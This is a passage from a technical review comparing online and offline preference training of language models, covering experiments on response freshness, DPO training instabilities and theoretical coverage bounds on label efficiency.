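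The two main experiments use "offline" and "online" differently. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline arm learns from the starting model's own responses, labelled by a reward model or an answer checker, which is nearly what Swamy and colleagues' online arm does. Swamy and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of replacing other models' responses with the policy's own, and Lanchantin and colleagues measured the further benefit of keeping those responses up to date. All of Lanchantin and colleagues' arms use the same source of reward, so a simple reward model cannot by itself explain why the arms with refreshed responses did better.

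Lanchantin and colleagues found that how fresh the responses were mattered more than which loss the model trained on. If local minima peculiar to the DPO loss were the main obstacle, GRPO should have had a consistent advantage over online DPO, but it did not. Training on all pairs of correct and incorrect responses made no substantial difference, nor did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. The results don't rule out local minima as an explanation for the advantage of online training, since each refresh of the data changes the loss, and weights that are stuck on one batch may not be stuck on the next.

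However, DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly. Raising Adam's epsilon, the constant that limits how much the optimiser magnifies small gradients, made this less common. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that a small epsilon produces noisy updates where the loss is flat. In the mathematics runs, keeping the reference policy fixed sometimes made responses collapse to very short lengths, and accuracy also fell. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use on general instructions.

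The experiment covers only one starting model, and the standard errors for the mathematics results measure variation between sampled answers, not between training runs. The reward model for general instructions also favoured long responses, although AlpacaEval corrects for length.

### A gap without local optima

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show theoretically that online training can beat offline training even when bad local optima are impossible. They study log-linear policies that can represent the optimum, with Bradley-Terry labels. The DPO loss is then convex in the weights. In each round, the learner samples pairs from the current policy, obtains new labels and runs DPO. They assume that every round finds the minimum of its loss.

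Their explanation is that coverage improves during training. In the earlier plateau example, the reference policy gives the good response once in 1,000 attempts. Only about two in every 1,000 sampled pairs contain one good and one bad response, and the rest give no information about the reward gap. Once the policy gives the good response half the time, half of all pairs are informative. A rough first estimate is therefore enough to make the next batch much more useful.

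Coverage compares how much the responses' features vary under the sampling policy and under the optimal policy. The coverage number C is the smallest factor that makes the variation under the sampling policy, once multiplied by it, at least match the variation under the optimal policy in every direction. In the plateau example with β = 0.1, C is about 42 at the start and 0.17 once the two responses are equally common.

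With C now standing for the worst such number among policies up to a fixed distance from the optimum, the number of labels needed to bring the error in the weights down to ε is, ignoring constants and the number of features,

- at least C/ε² for any method that uses only pairs from the starting policy, in the worst case,
- about C · log(1/ε) for online DPO.

For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 100,000 labels and the second gives 2,300. The second formula cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because the labels are random. Even with ideal pairs, the number of labels needed to estimate a reward gap to within ε grows as 1/ε². The safer reading is that online sampling stops poor coverage from multiplying that number.

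The offline bound applies to every possible method, so a better optimiser or an escape from a local minimum could not avoid it. It also applies to training a reward model on the fixed pairs and then sampling from the policy, because this adds no new labels. Improving coverage in this sense therefore cannot explain the gap that Swamy and colleagues found. The coverage explanation more closely matches Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, where the reward model or answer checker labels every new response and provides the ground truth.

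Kim, Yun and colleagues report that on-policy DPO also outperformed offline DPO on practical alignment tasks and improved steadily with each round. Their theory, however, guarantees convergence in two rounds, whatever the coverage of the starting policy, when on-policy samples are combined with a sampler that uses the responses' features to choose informative pairs. These pairs can be chosen before training starts.
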